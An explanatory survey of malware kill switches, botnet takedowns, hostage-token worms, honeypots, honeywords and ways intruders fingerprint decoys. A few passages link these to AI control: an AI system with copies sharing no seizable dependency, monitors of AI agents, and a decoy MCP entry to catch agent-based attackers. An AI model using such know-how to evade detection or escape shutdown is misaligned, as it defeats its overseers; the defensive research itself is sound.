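The registration did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. It also failed to stop the worm on many company networks that send web traffic through an intermediary server called a proxy. Recorded Future's *WannaCry Ransomware Analysis* reports that the worm could not use a proxy, so its connection failed and the attack went ahead. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, told companies to make the address reachable without a proxy and not to block it. Administrators normally block addresses that malware contacts, but blocking this one would have let the attack proceed.

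Somebody also has to keep the address working for as long as infected machines exist. Jamie Hankins, who registered it with Hutchins, said the address prevented about 60 million detonations in June 2019 alone. If that figure is a count of connections, it may be too high, because some altered versions of the worm would contact the address and ignore the result.

New versions appeared within days. In *WannaCry New Variants Detected*, the researcher msuiche reported finding one that checked a different address, which he registered immediately. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced on 15 May that the company had registered another such address, which was receiving about one connection a second. Another version skipped the check. An analyst quoted in SecurityWeek's *Patched WannaCry Ransomware Has No Kill Switch* found that it differed from the usual version by only two bytes.

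Versions without a working switch became the most common. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos detected 5.1 million attempted infections, involving 12,481 different files. The original file turned up only 40 times, partly because a copy that reaches the switch's address exits before it attacks anyone. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, and every one bypassed the switch.

Every one of these versions also contained a damaged archive. The archive held the part of WannaCry that encrypts files, so they spread without encrypting anything. They also gave some protection against the original worm, which skipped any machine that already had a copy.

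It's unclear who removed the switch. The analyst quoted by SecurityWeek thought the same group ran both versions. Mackenzie doubted it, because somebody had edited the finished program directly, which suggests they lacked the source code. Mackenzie's reasoning seems stronger, since the original developers could have rebuilt the worm with a working archive. The defenders were lucky either way, because whoever could change two bytes could probably have found an intact archive in the original worm.

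### NotPetya

NotPetya, which began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, looked in a machine's Windows folder for a file with its own name, *perfc*, before doing any damage. If it found one, it exited, presumably to avoid infecting the machine twice. Researchers soon realised that anyone could protect a computer by creating an empty file with that name in that folder.

This was a much weaker control than WannaCry's. Every copy of WannaCry checked the same public place, so one person could respond to all of them. NotPetya checked the local disk instead, so somebody had to put the file on each machine before the worm arrived. An IT department could do that across its own network in minutes if it learned of the file in time, but it couldn't protect other networks.

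Few people heard in time. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could reach computers that had the patch. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

### Taking over a botnet

Defenders have more ways to stop a botnet than a worm, because a botnet's machines have to receive orders. Police can seize the command-and-control servers, though the machines may then switch to a backup. Defenders can also redirect the machines to a sinkhole, which is a server the defenders control. If the malware accepts their commands, they can tell it to uninstall itself.

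Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and assembled a botnet of millions of Windows machines, made sinkholing expensive. Each day, every infected machine used the date to calculate a new list of domain names and tried to contact them. The operators could run the same calculation, register one name and wait for the machines to connect. But defenders who have reverse-engineered the program can also run the calculation, and scrapbird's *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch* describes how they register such names before the operators do.

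Early versions of the Conficker worm generated 250 domain names a day, and an alliance of technology companies and domain registries kept up. A new version in March 2009 generated 50,000 a day, and each infected machine tried 500 of them, so any given name had a 1% chance of being on a particular machine's list that day. An operator who registered 100 names would reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% of the machines. The defenders therefore had to block the operators from using nearly all 50,000 names every day, across more than 100 domain endings such as .uk and .br.

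The alliance largely succeeded, but computers infected with Conficker could also pass files directly to each other. In April 2009, Conficker's operators used this method to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some of them.

The defenders could not send the infected machines a program to remove Conficker, because the worm accepted only files that carried its operators' cryptographic signature. Cutting off a botnet's orders evidently does little to get owners to clean their machines. Six years after the alliance sinkholed the botnet, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the operators had abandoned it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

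In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that American investigators had found on more than 1.6 million computers since April 2020. They used its update system to send the infected machines a replacement file, which directed them to police-controlled servers and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. The three-month delay probably gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the police file did not remove.

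Emotet's operators returned that November. They used another botnet, TrickBot, to install a new version, and by March 2022 it had infected about 130,000 machines, or 8% of the earlier count. That total does not distinguish reinfected machines from new victims. The takedown stopped Emotet for about ten months and left its operators with a much smaller network. This is a good result for a police operation, but the people who could rebuild Emotet were still free.

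### Changing software on strangers' computers

Most people whose computers ran the police file didn't know their machines were infected, and none had asked for help. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, even with good intentions, but it exempts lawfully authorized police investigations. A security company that sends an uninstall order on its own initiative therefore risks prosecution, while the police can send one with a court's permission.

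The FBI was cautious at first. In 2011 a court let it replace the servers of a botnet called Coreflood and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the malware. The malware started again whenever a machine restarted, so the FBI had to keep repeating the command. It uninstalled Coreflood only for owners who gave written consent. Since December 2016, federal rules have allowed a single judge to issue a warrant covering hacked computers in five or more judicial districts.

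Such a warrant doesn't settle what can be done to computers abroad. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an internet address that an abandoned version of PlugX, a spying program that spreads on USB sticks, still contacted for orders. At least 90,000 infected machines contacted it each day, and over the following months they came from more than 170 countries. Sekoia could have sent all of them PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, but it left that decision to each country's authorities. The FBI obtained warrants and by January 2025 had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers, though an infected USB stick can reinfect them.

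The argument for cleaning machines without consent is that infected machines harm other people and many owners never act, as happened with Conficker. But nobody has tested the uninstaller on every machine it will reach, which may include a hospital scanner or a factory controller, and the owner may not know whom to blame if something breaks. Sekoia's approach was slow and left many machines infected, but it gave the decision to authorities who could answer to the owners. That tradeoff seems fair when the malware is dormant, but it would be harder to defend if the machines were attacking a hospital.

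### Botnets without a central server

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, had no central server to seize, and Martin explains that ordinary sinkholing therefore had nothing to redirect. Instead, each infected machine kept a list of others it could contact. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company attacked those lists on 31 August 2026.

Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checked whether the others on its list were still online, and it eventually dropped those that did not respond. It accepted any newcomer that followed the protocol, without verifying its identity. CrowdStrike joined the network, got machines to remove the genuine entries from their lists, and inserted its own sinkholes. CrowdStrike started with the publicly reachable machines that relayed traffic for the rest. Most of the others were behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole.

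Sality's design had survived for two decades because it needed no maintenance, but the operator could not update it to fix the weakness. Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

The botnet by then had more than 15,000 machines, far below the peak of one million that Europol gave, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). CrowdStrike changed only the malware's address lists and left the malware in place. It probably could not have sent an uninstaller, because Sality checked the signature on any program it received. Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find and notify the victims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Until owners remove Sality,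 it can keep spreading through shared folders and USB sticks without an operator.

### Public ledgers as control channels

Other operators publish their servers' addresses in places that defenders cannot easily shut down. The operators of Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, wrote them into transactions on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. Nobody can delete an entry from it. The malware could also find its instructions through the file-sharing network BitTorrent or the titles of Google Calendar events.

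A ledger entry only gives the address of a server, however, and that server is an ordinary machine that somebody can seize. But the operator can then publish a new address. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the company, Google and Shadowserver therefore disrupted all three of these channels and the servers at the same time, 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. If they had missed one, the operators could have used it to restore the others.

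Redundant channels favour the attacker. If defenders have a 90% chance of cutting each of four independent channels, they have only a 66% chance of cutting all four.

Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* describes a worm from the same month that instead found its server's address in signed changes to code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Taking down the current address did not stop active infections, because the attackers could sign a new address. Without the attackers' key, defenders could not forge an entry that led to a sinkhole. They could still turn to GitHub, which can remove accounts and files, whereas a blockchain has no equivalent operator.

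### Worms that threaten damage

That worm belonged to the Shai-Hulud family, which first appeared in September 2025 and spreads through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The family also includes ChainDrop, the worm mentioned earlier that uses stolen credentials to infect packages. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages in the second wave, which began on 24 November 2025. Together they had more than 20 million downloads a week.

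Shai-Hulud 2.0 could spread without a command-and-control server, since each copy carried everything needed to make the next. It used GitHub to store the data it stole. But every copy spread through npm, so one company could close that route. The last infected package Datadog saw appeared at 6 p.m. UTC on the first day, which Datadog took as a sign that npm had stepped in.

If the worm could find no usable GitHub or npm credentials, it also tried to delete everything in the user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. Unit 42 (2025), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this a shift from data theft to "punitive sabotage". Defenders who cut an infected machine off from GitHub might set off the deletion.

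The 2026 versions made this a deliberate threat. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a program left running on a developer's computer that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen access token still worked. If the developer revoked the token, the program would delete the home directory. ChainDrop used the same trap in August 2026. Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026) warned that revoking the credentials, the correct response in almost every earlier incident, was "the one thing you should not do first".

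A version of the Shai-Hulud worm found in October in a package for the software company Tensorlake contains a token that The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) calls a "hostage token". The worm repeatedly checks with GitHub whether the token is still valid. Once the token is no longer valid, the worm runs whatever code the attacker has supplied, probably to destroy data. The worm looks up its server's address on the Ethereum blockchain and uses GitHub as a backup for storing stolen data.

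Defenders can still use revocation as a kill switch against the thief if they first shut down the infected machine or stop the monitoring program, and then revoke the token from a clean computer. Just unplugging the network cable is risky, because the monitor might treat a failed check as a revoked token.

Delaying revocation gives the thief more time to use the token. While StepSecurity (2026) was tracking ChainDrop, the worm kept republishing itself with newly stolen credentials. For a developer with good backups, losing a home directory may be the smaller harm, so immediate revocation may be the better choice. GitHub would face a harder decision about revoking thousands of stolen tokens at once, because doing so could stop much of the theft but also immediately wipe many of its customers' machines.

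Defenders can stop a spreading program everywhere at once only if all its copies depend on something that defenders can seize without setting off something worse. WannaCry's copies depended on a web address, and Shai-Hulud's depended on a company that was willing to act. The same applies to an AI system with copies in several places. If the copies share nothing that anyone can seize, defenders have to patch and clean every machine, as they did in 1988.

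## How do honeypots and other decoys catch malicious software?

Defenders need a copy of a malicious program before they can find a check like WannaCry's or the address of a botnet's server. Honeypots are one of the main ways to collect copies. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so nearly everything a visitor leaves behind is worth studying.

### Early traps

In August 1986 an intruder broke into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where Clifford Stoll worked. The laboratory let him carry on so that it could trace him, and over the next ten months it watched him attack about 450 computers, many of them military. But he seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes, so telephone technicians could trace him only as far as a German city.

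*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how staff used fake files to keep an intruder online. They invented memos about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and attached an alarm to them. Only the files' owner and a system manager could open them, so an ordinary user could not set off the alarm by accident. The intruder, who had stolen a manager's privileges, spent more than an hour reading the memos, and technicians completed the trace. The files also mentioned further documents, available by post from a secretary who didn't exist. A few months later, somebody in the United States wrote to her asking to join the mailing list, which suggested that the intruder was passing on what he read.

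Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories began adding fake services to the company's internet gateway in 1990, mostly to find out how often people tried to break in. In January 1991 an intruder tried to make the gateway mail him its password file. *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick's paper, recounts that he sent a fake one, whose passwords, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time". When the intruder came back, Cheswick imitated a badly run computer by hand. He pretended the machine was extremely slow because he couldn't type replies as fast as a computer would. The intruder still believed in it enough to try several times to delete all its files.

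Cheswick and his colleagues then built a "Jail", a closed-off part of a real computer stocked with tempting files, and recorded what the intruder did there. Investigators later identified the intruder in the Netherlands, where hacking was still legal. Cheswick concluded that the Jail had been educational but "not worth the effort", because it was hard to make convincing and never quite secure. He recommended using a throwaway machine with real security holes and a second machine to record its traffic.

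The Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, later built whole networks on roughly that plan. Its *Know Your Enemy* (2001) gives the purpose as learning the tools, tactics and motives of malicious hackers. Spitzner (2002), in *HOSUS (Honeypot Surveillance System)*, called a honeypot a security resource whose value lies in being "probed, attacked, or compromised". By May 2003 he was using a definition based on unauthorized or illicit use, which members of a honeypot mailing list had developed, according to an excerpt from the book *Know Your Enemy*. The newer definition better fits a fake password, which a thief can use but not break into.

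### How a honeypot captures a worm

Stoll and Cheswick each spent months on one person. A worm attacks thousands of addresses without any person at the keyboard, so defenders need to automate the trap as well. Baecher, Koetter and colleagues (2006), in *The Nepenthes Platform*, describe a honeypot that does this. A typical capture goes as follows:

1. A worm on an infected machine scans for victims and connects to an address where the honeypot is listening.
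2. The honeypot answers as a vulnerable service would. It imitates only the parts of the conversation that the worm depends on, often a few correct bytes in the right places.
3. The worm sends its attack, which includes a short program that would make a real victim download the rest of the worm. The honeypot doesn't run this program. It unscrambles it and searches it for the download address and any login details.
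4. The honeypot downloads the worm from that address.
5. It stores the file and can forward it to a shared database or an antivirus company.

Some worms try to open a command line instead. Nepenthes gives them a crude imitation of the Windows command line, lets them write their download commands to a simulated file, and reads the download address from that file.

Antivirus companies use the stored copy to write a signature, a pattern that identifies the same worm on other machines. Analysts can also run the copy or take it apart to find the servers it contacts, which police and security companies need to know for a seizure or a sinkhole. Baecher and colleagues and other organisations that used the platform gave antivirus companies thousands of samples the companies hadn't seen before.

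The fourth step makthe honeypot contact someone else's machine, possibly another victim's. Baecher and colleagues were comfortable with this because any infected computer would have made the same request. That seems reasonable for a single download, and an operator who disagrees can turn the step off and still detect the attack.

Capturing malware can reveal much more than its signature. RWTH Aachen University in Germany, which had about 40,000 computer users, ran the honeypot Nepenthes on its network and quarantined infected machines. In April 2006, a honeypot alarm identified one infected machine. By watching what it did next, researchers found that it kept sending stolen passwords to a server in the United States. *Advanced Honeypot-Based Intrusion Detection* (Göbel, Hektor and Holz, 2006) reports that the server's logs held more than 6.6 million entries, stolen in nine days from machines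 at over 39,000 internet addresses. The entries included full details of more than 280 bank accounts. The university passed the material to DFN-CERT, a German computer emergency team.

### Simulated and real honeypots

Nepenthes is a low-interaction honeypot, which means it imitates a computer and lets intruders do little. A high-interaction honeypot is a real computer with real software, left for intruders to take over.

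A low-interaction honeypot needs little hardware. Baecher and colleagues ran theirs on more than 16,000 addresses from one physical machine. It is also fairly safe, because the intruder never controls a working computer, but it mostly records attacks that its designers anticipated. Spitzner explains that the imitation generally just returns an error message when a visitor does something it wasn't built to handle.

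Honeyd, another low-interaction honeypot, can simulate thousands of computers at unused addresses on a network. It intercepts the traffic for those addresses and answers each message in the style of a chosen operating system, because intruders identify systems by small differences in how the systems format network messages. In *A Virtual Honeypot Framework*, Provos tested this imitation with Nmap, a popular scanning program. Nmap correctly named the simulated operating system in 555 of 600 cases and narrowed another 37 to a short list. Operators can attach simple imitation services to each address, or forward interesting connections to a real machine.

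High-interaction honeypots record activity that the designers of a simulation might not have anticipated. On one of the Honeynet Project's networks, an intruder sent coded commands through an obscure protocol designed for carrying voice calls. A simulated computer that didn't support the protocol would have captured little or none of this. However, somebody has to maintain each high-interaction honeypot, study what happens on it and rebuild it afterwards. Virtual machines reduce the hardware cost, but not the work of understanding an intruder. Baecher and colleagues mention a system called Potemkin that presented more than 64,000 high-interaction honeypots on ten servers, although its published results covered only ten minutes.

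The choice depends largely on the adversary. A worm that follows fixed instructions needs only the expected answers, so a simulation is enough. A person soon tries something outside the script, and Göbel and colleagues say plainly that a human would easily spot Nepenthes. (Language models can now improvise the missing answers, which narrows this gap.)

### Containing a honeypot

An intruder who takes over a real computer can use it to attack other people's computers. LinuxSecurity's *Know The Enemy* therefore lists two essential requirements for every honeynet, or network of honeypots. Data capture records what the intruder does, and data control limits what he can do to anyone else.

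Operators route all traffic to and from the honeypots through a device called a Honeywall. It lets attacks in but restricts what goes out by counting outgoing connections and inspecting them for known attacks. The Honeynet Project distributed software that could block or alter attack traffic, and other tools that restricted an intruder's bandwidth. A separate program hidden in the honeypot's operating system records activity there, including what the intruder types over an encrypted connection.

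The simplest way to contain an attack is to block all outgoing traffic, but then the operator learns much less. A worm may need to download its main program or contact its controller before it does anything interesting, and a human attacker who finds all outgoing traffic blocked may leave. Limiting the number of outgoing connections is a compromise. A worm like Code Red that sends 50 probes a second would make 180,000 attempts in an hour, and a limit of ten connections an hour would stop nearly all of them. The same limit gives much less protection against a human attacker, who may need only one connection to a carefully chosen target.

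An intruder can use a decoy to attack other systems, as happened with Cheswick's Jail. The Berferd intruder used it to attack about a hundred other sites. He didn't break into any of them, and only three noticed the attempts. Cheswick explained the situation only to those three, so the other sites had no say in whether the Jail stayed open. The three sites' administrators asked him to keep it open because a full record of the intruder's actions was more useful to them than guesswork.

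Stoll's laboratory relied on an operator with a kind of kill switch. When the intruder logged in, an alarm paged the operator, who watched the session live. The operator could disconnect the intruder immediately if he began to delete files, or add noise to the line if he approached sensitive material. The noise looked like a bad connection, so it didn't reveal that anyone was watching. This worked well for one patient man who typed his commands, but an operator could not keep up with a worm, so the limits on a modern honeypot have to work automatically.

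### The chance of touching a decoy

None of this helps unless the intruder reaches a decoy. Suppose that a network has *N* machines, *d* of them decoys, and that an intruder probes *k* different machines without being able to tell which are real. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* machines from *N*, and C(*N* − *d*, *k*) of those choices include no decoy. The chance of touching at least one decoy is therefore

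**1 − C(*N* − *d*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)**

If 10 of 100 machines are decoys, an intruder's first probe has a 90/100 chance of landing on a real machine. If it does, the second has an 89/99 chance, and so on. The first five probes have a 58% chance of all missing the decoys, so the chance of an alarm is 42%. It rises to about 90% after 20 probes.

The decoys detect a search well, but the alarm may come late. An intruder on this network touches about eight real machines, on average, before the first decoy, and may find all he needs on one of them.

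Adding simulated decoys, which take few resources to run, considerably improves the odds of catching an intruder. If the same network has another 80 unused addresses and Honeyd simulates a machine at each one, the network has 90 real machines and 90 decoys. Five probes then have a 97% chance of reaching at least one decoy, and on average the intruder touches about one real machine before its first decoy.

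Aachen used far fewer decoys, at about 180 addresses in a space of 196,608, or roughly one in 1,100. An infected machine that probed this space at random would have an even chance of touching a decoy after about 760 probes (15 seconds at 50 probes a second) and a 99% chance after about 5,000 (100 seconds). Göbel and colleagues used these decoys alongside other detectors and found hundreds of infected machines.

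Decoys are particularly useful for catching worms that search for targets too slowly to trigger other detectors. One such detector flagged any machine that tried to open 50 connections within three minutes. It would catch a fast worm well before the decoys did, because 50 random probes have less than a 5% chance of touching a decoy. But a worm that sent ten probes a minute would never trigger that detector, and it would have an even chance of touching a decoy in about an hour and a quarter.

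The formula assumes that the intruder chooses at random. A decoy will do better than the formula predicts if it looks more tempting than the real machines, and worse if the intruder can recognise it. The formula also counts any contact with a decoy, whereas Nepenthes responds only to attacks on the flaws it imitates.

### Curing and slowing worms

Since infected machines contact honeypots on their own, Provos considered using that contact to cure them. He simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines on an internet of about 4.3 billion addresses. Any infected machine that contacted a honeypot became immune one second later. When the honeypots started an hour after the outbreak, every vulnerable machine had already been infected. When they started after 20 minutes, about 262,000 honeypots prevented the worm from reaching all the vulnerable machines.

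At 50 random probes a second, an infected machine at first finds a vulnerable one about every four minutes and one of the 262,000 honeypots about every five and a half minutes. It therefore infects slightly more than one other machine before it hits a honeypot and is cured, so the worm keeps growing slowly until victims become scarcer. The worm would shrink from the start only if there were more honeypots than vulnerable machines.

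Provos assumed somebody would have the cure in advance, which is difficult when the flaw is unknown. A private defender who cured a stranger's computer would also face the legal problem that led police to seek warrants before uninstalling botnet software.

The LaBrea tarpit avoids that problem because it only keeps the worm waiting and changes nothing on the infected machine. To find unused addresses, LaBrea monitors a router's requests for the machine at a particular address. If no machine replies within three seconds, LaBrea claims the address. A trapped connection normally hangs until the infected machine times out, but according to LaBrea's manual, a second mode keeps the connection in a state that never times out.

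In *LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, Leonard (2001) forwarded network operators an email with Tom Liston's first results from LaBrea. Liston ran it on an old computer without a hard disk, using 50 unused addresses. In ten minutes it caught 54 connections, almost certainly from Code Red, and held them for an average of one minute and 41 seconds each, or about an hour and a half in total.

That means LaBrea was holding only about nine connections at any moment. A worm that scans with many connections at once loses just one of them each time it hits the tarpit. A single tarpit can protect its own network, especially from a machine already inside, but slowing a worm across the internet would take a great many. LaBrea also collects very little data. It held another scanner for 24 minutes and received 170 bytes, far too few to hold a worm's code. An operator who wants a sample needs something like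 Nepenthes, which responds to the attack as a vulnerable machine would.

### Why most decoy alarms are true

Most alerts about AI agents can be false even when the monitor is accurate, because dangerous runs are rare. The same applies to network alarms. Suppose that in one month a company's staff make a million connections and an intruder makes 20. A detector that inspects every connection catches 90% of the intruder's and wrongly flags 0.1% of the staff's. It raises 18 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true.

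Now suppose that a tenth of the company's machines are decoys. On average, two of the intruder's 20 connections reach one. One connection from the staff also does, because somebody mistypes an address. Two of the three resulting alarms are therefore true. The first detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1,000 to nine for two-thirds of its alarms to be true.

The detector caught 18 of the intruder's connections and the decoys caught only two, but the decoys receive almost no legitimate traffic that could set off a false alarm. In a month without an intruder, staff would have one false alarm to check from the decoys, compared with 1,000 from the detector. A company would benefit from using both and responding to decoy alarms first.

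Nepenthes had produced no false alarms at Aachen when Göbel and colleagues wrote about it, partly because it raised an alarm only when it was attacked. Someone connecting to it through a mistyped address would not have triggered one.

The advantage disappears if people have a reason to touch the decoy. Cheswick set an alarm on "finger", a service that answered questions about a computer's users. It received about a dozen requests a day, most of them legitimate. He eventually answered the general requests and kept the alarm for requests about an account he had invented.

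### Intruders who know where they are going

The contact formula applies to an intruder who searches. An intruder who already knows which server he wants, and has a working password for it, may go straight there. If he does, he won't touch a decoy elsewhere, however many there are. The same is true of a malicious program that carries a list of targets.

Defenders can place decoys where such an intruder will go anyway. The intruder in Stoll's case had been searching computers for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi", so the laboratory wrote memos about SDI and left them on a machine he already used.

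One modern honeytoken detects intruders on the computers of programmers who use AI agents. These agents keep a settings file that lists the services they can connect to, and an intruder may read it to find out where to go next. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* explains how to add a false entry called "vault", which leads to a fake server with tools that supposedly read company secrets. (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.) If someone asks the server what it can do, the owner gets an alert. If they then try to use one of the tools, a second alert shows what they were looking for. The server can also return false cloud passwords that trigger another alert when the intruder tries them.

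The drawback is that the programmer's own agent reads the same file. Unless the programmer disables the entry for that agent, it will connect to the decoy and set off the alarm in every session. Autonomous software makes it harder to assume that nothing legitimate will touch a decoy, because an agent may open things that no employee would bother with.

Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, put decoys in every user's account to deal with the theft of password files. A well-run system stores each password only as a hash, a scrambled version it can check against what a user types. A thief with the file can still guess passwords on his own computers, scramble each guess and look for a match. Administrators sometimes add fake accounts to catch him, but he may recognise them or be interested in only one real person.

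With honeywords, the password file contains 20 hashes for each user. One is for the real password and the other 19 are for false ones. A separate, well-protected computer called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password's hash, for example 13. When somebody logs in, the main system finds which of the 20 hashes matches and sends its position to the honeychecker. If the position is 13, the login is normal. If it is any other, somebody has typed one of the false passwords, which exist only in the file, and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

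A thief who has cracked all 20 passwords listed for an account and can't tell them apart has a 5% chance of choosing the real one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. If he tries two accounts, he has a 1 in 400 chance of getting into both unnoticed. The false passwords can be useful even if they aren't very convincing. If he can pick the real one three times out of four, trying ten accounts still gives him a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

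The method works only if a thief doesn't break into both computers, so Juels and Rivest suggest giving them different administrators or different operating systems. A thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets a list of positions but no passwords. If he breaks into both, the company is no worse off than it would have been without honeywords.

The alarm can send an administrator a silent message, shut down the whole system until every user has a new password, or trigger something in between. Automating a full shutdown would be risky, because anyone with the stolen file could cause one by deliberately typing a false password. A quiet alert, or a login that leads to a honeypot, is harder for the thief to exploit.

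Honeywords do not help if, for example, a thief tricks a user into revealing a password or records it on an infected computer, because the thief then gets the real password without any decoys.

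## When do intruders recognise a decoy?

A decoy catches only intruders who mistake it for a real machine, and many decoys are easy to recognise, sometimes from a single message. The formula for the chance of touching a decoy doesn't account for this, because it assumes that intruders can't tell decoys from real machines. *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait*, a long-term study of decoy login servers by Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues (2025), reports that some attackers actively search for decoys.

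### What gives a decoy away

Intruders most often recognise a decoy because it imitates a real system imperfectly. Cowrie, a popular honeypot that imitates a server with remote login, pretends to install any program an intruder asks for. *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* (Ullrich, 2026) mentions attackers who try to install programs that don't exist, which would produce an error on a real server.

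Default settings are even easier to spot. Conpot, which imitates industrial control equipment, gives its plant name as "Mouser Factory" unless the operator changes it. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) uses that name as one of its tests for honeypots.

A decoy may also lack signs of human use. The fuel level in a filling station's tank falls as customers fill their cars and jumps when a tanker arrives. GasPot, a honeypot that imitates a tank's gauge, gives readings that stay the same or change too predictably. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, adds that GasPot answers faster than a real gauge. A honeypot that records everything an intruder does may instead run commands slowly.

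Restricted outgoing traffic is the hardest sign of a decoy to remove, because a responsible operator has to restrict it. An intruder can send an email through the machine to his own account and see whether it arrives. If the operator lets such messages through, intruders can use the honeypot to send spam.

### How many honeypots can be identified remotely

Vetterl and Clayton showed in *Bitter Harvest* (2018) that one message could expose thousands of honeypots. Honeypot developers usually use ready-made code to handle network messages. That code follows the published standards, but the standards leave some details open, such as the filler bytes in messages that set up a remote login. OpenSSH, the most widely used login server, filled them with zeros, while the code behind the Cowrie honeypot used random values.

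To find such differences, the researchers sent millions of slightly odd messages to real servers and honeypots in their laboratory. They then sent the messages that produced the most distinctive replies to servers across the internet and found 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds. The test left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so an operator wouldn't know that an attacker had used it.

For login servers, the error rate was about 1.8%. The researchers measured it against their own closer inspection of the replies, because no public list of honeypots exists. For the same reason, nobody knows what share of all honeypots the 7,605 represented. Many operators had made their honeypots easier to detect by neglecting updates. A trick published in 2014 could still expose 546 of the 758 honeypots running an older program called Kippo.

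As a remedy, Vetterl and Clayton proposed that honeypots use the same network code as the systems they imitate, and they built a modified version of OpenSSH for Cowrie. But honeypots remained easy to find. In *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021), Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis identified 21,855 of them.

More recent studies have looked at particular kinds of equipment. In January 2025, Mladenov and colleagues found about 150,000 internet addresses that appeared to run industrial control systems, and suspected that about 25% were honeypots, up from 15% the previous April. Besides default settings, they looked at where a machine was and how many services it offered. A fuel gauge in a data centre is suspicious, as is a controller that answers on thousands of ports. These signs are weaker evidence than a distinctive reply, and they had low confidence in about a third of the suspected honeypots.

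In the newest comparable scan, from January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues found 6,646 apparent medical-image servers and rejected 2,625 (39%) as honeypots or other false positives (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). Of these, 1,194 left out an identifier that the standard requires. An old version of Dicompot, the main honeypot of this type, could be recognised by its fixed identifier, and the latest version can be recognised because it sends none.

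Yaben and colleagues also ran Dicompot themselves for 324 days. Most visitors who sent it a basic connection test never asked for any patient data, and the researchers suspect that the more sophisticated ones had recognised the honeypot. They may be right, but some of the visitors may just have been counting servers, as the researchers' own scanner does. It also stops after the connection test, for ethical reasons.

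### How recognition changes the odds

On a network of 100 machines with 10 decoys, an intruder who probes 20 machines has about a 90% chance of touching a decoy. Suppose that he now recognises and avoids each decoy 80% of the time. Each probe has a 10% chance of landing on a decoy, which then has a 20% chance of fooling him, so the chance of an alarm is 2% per probe. Over 20 probes, the chance of at least one alarm is about

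**1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%**

More decoys can make up for this. If Honeyd simulates machines at 80 unused addresses, half the machines on the network are decoys. The chance of an alarm rises to 10% per probe, or 88% over 20 probes.

That assumes the intruder judges each decoy separately. If all the decoys run the same software, a test that exposes one exposes the rest. Suppose 80% of intruders have such a test. The original 10 decoys then catch only 18% of intruders, and adding more copies can't raise that above 20%. A defender would do better to use several kinds of decoy, for the same reason that two kill switches should not depend on the same account.

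### Experiments with professional intruders

An attacker may know that a network contains decoys without knowing which machines they are, so the common objection that decoys stop working once attackers know about them may not hold. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) tested how knowing that decoys may be present affects attackers. Their participants were red teamers, professionals who attack networks to test their security.

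Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical simulated company network with 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also had 50 decoys. These answered scans almost as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told one group with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network. They recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screens, and asked participants to report their progress. The analysis covers 123 people.

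| Group | People | Average alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines | Average successful attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

EternalBlue is the attack on Windows file sharing that WannaCry used, and the researchers had deliberately left some machines open to it.

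The decoys clearly hindered the participants. Those who faced decoys targeted about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for the others. All of them set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Six of them downloaded valuable files, compared with 13 of those without decoys, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The warning did not help people get past the decoys. People who were warned touched a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't, apparently because they went looking for the deception. They also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys. Eleven of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who weren't warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but it could also mean that some had learned to leave decoys alone.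 However, only one participant correctly identified any decoys. That person, who reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," also mistook several real machines for fakes.

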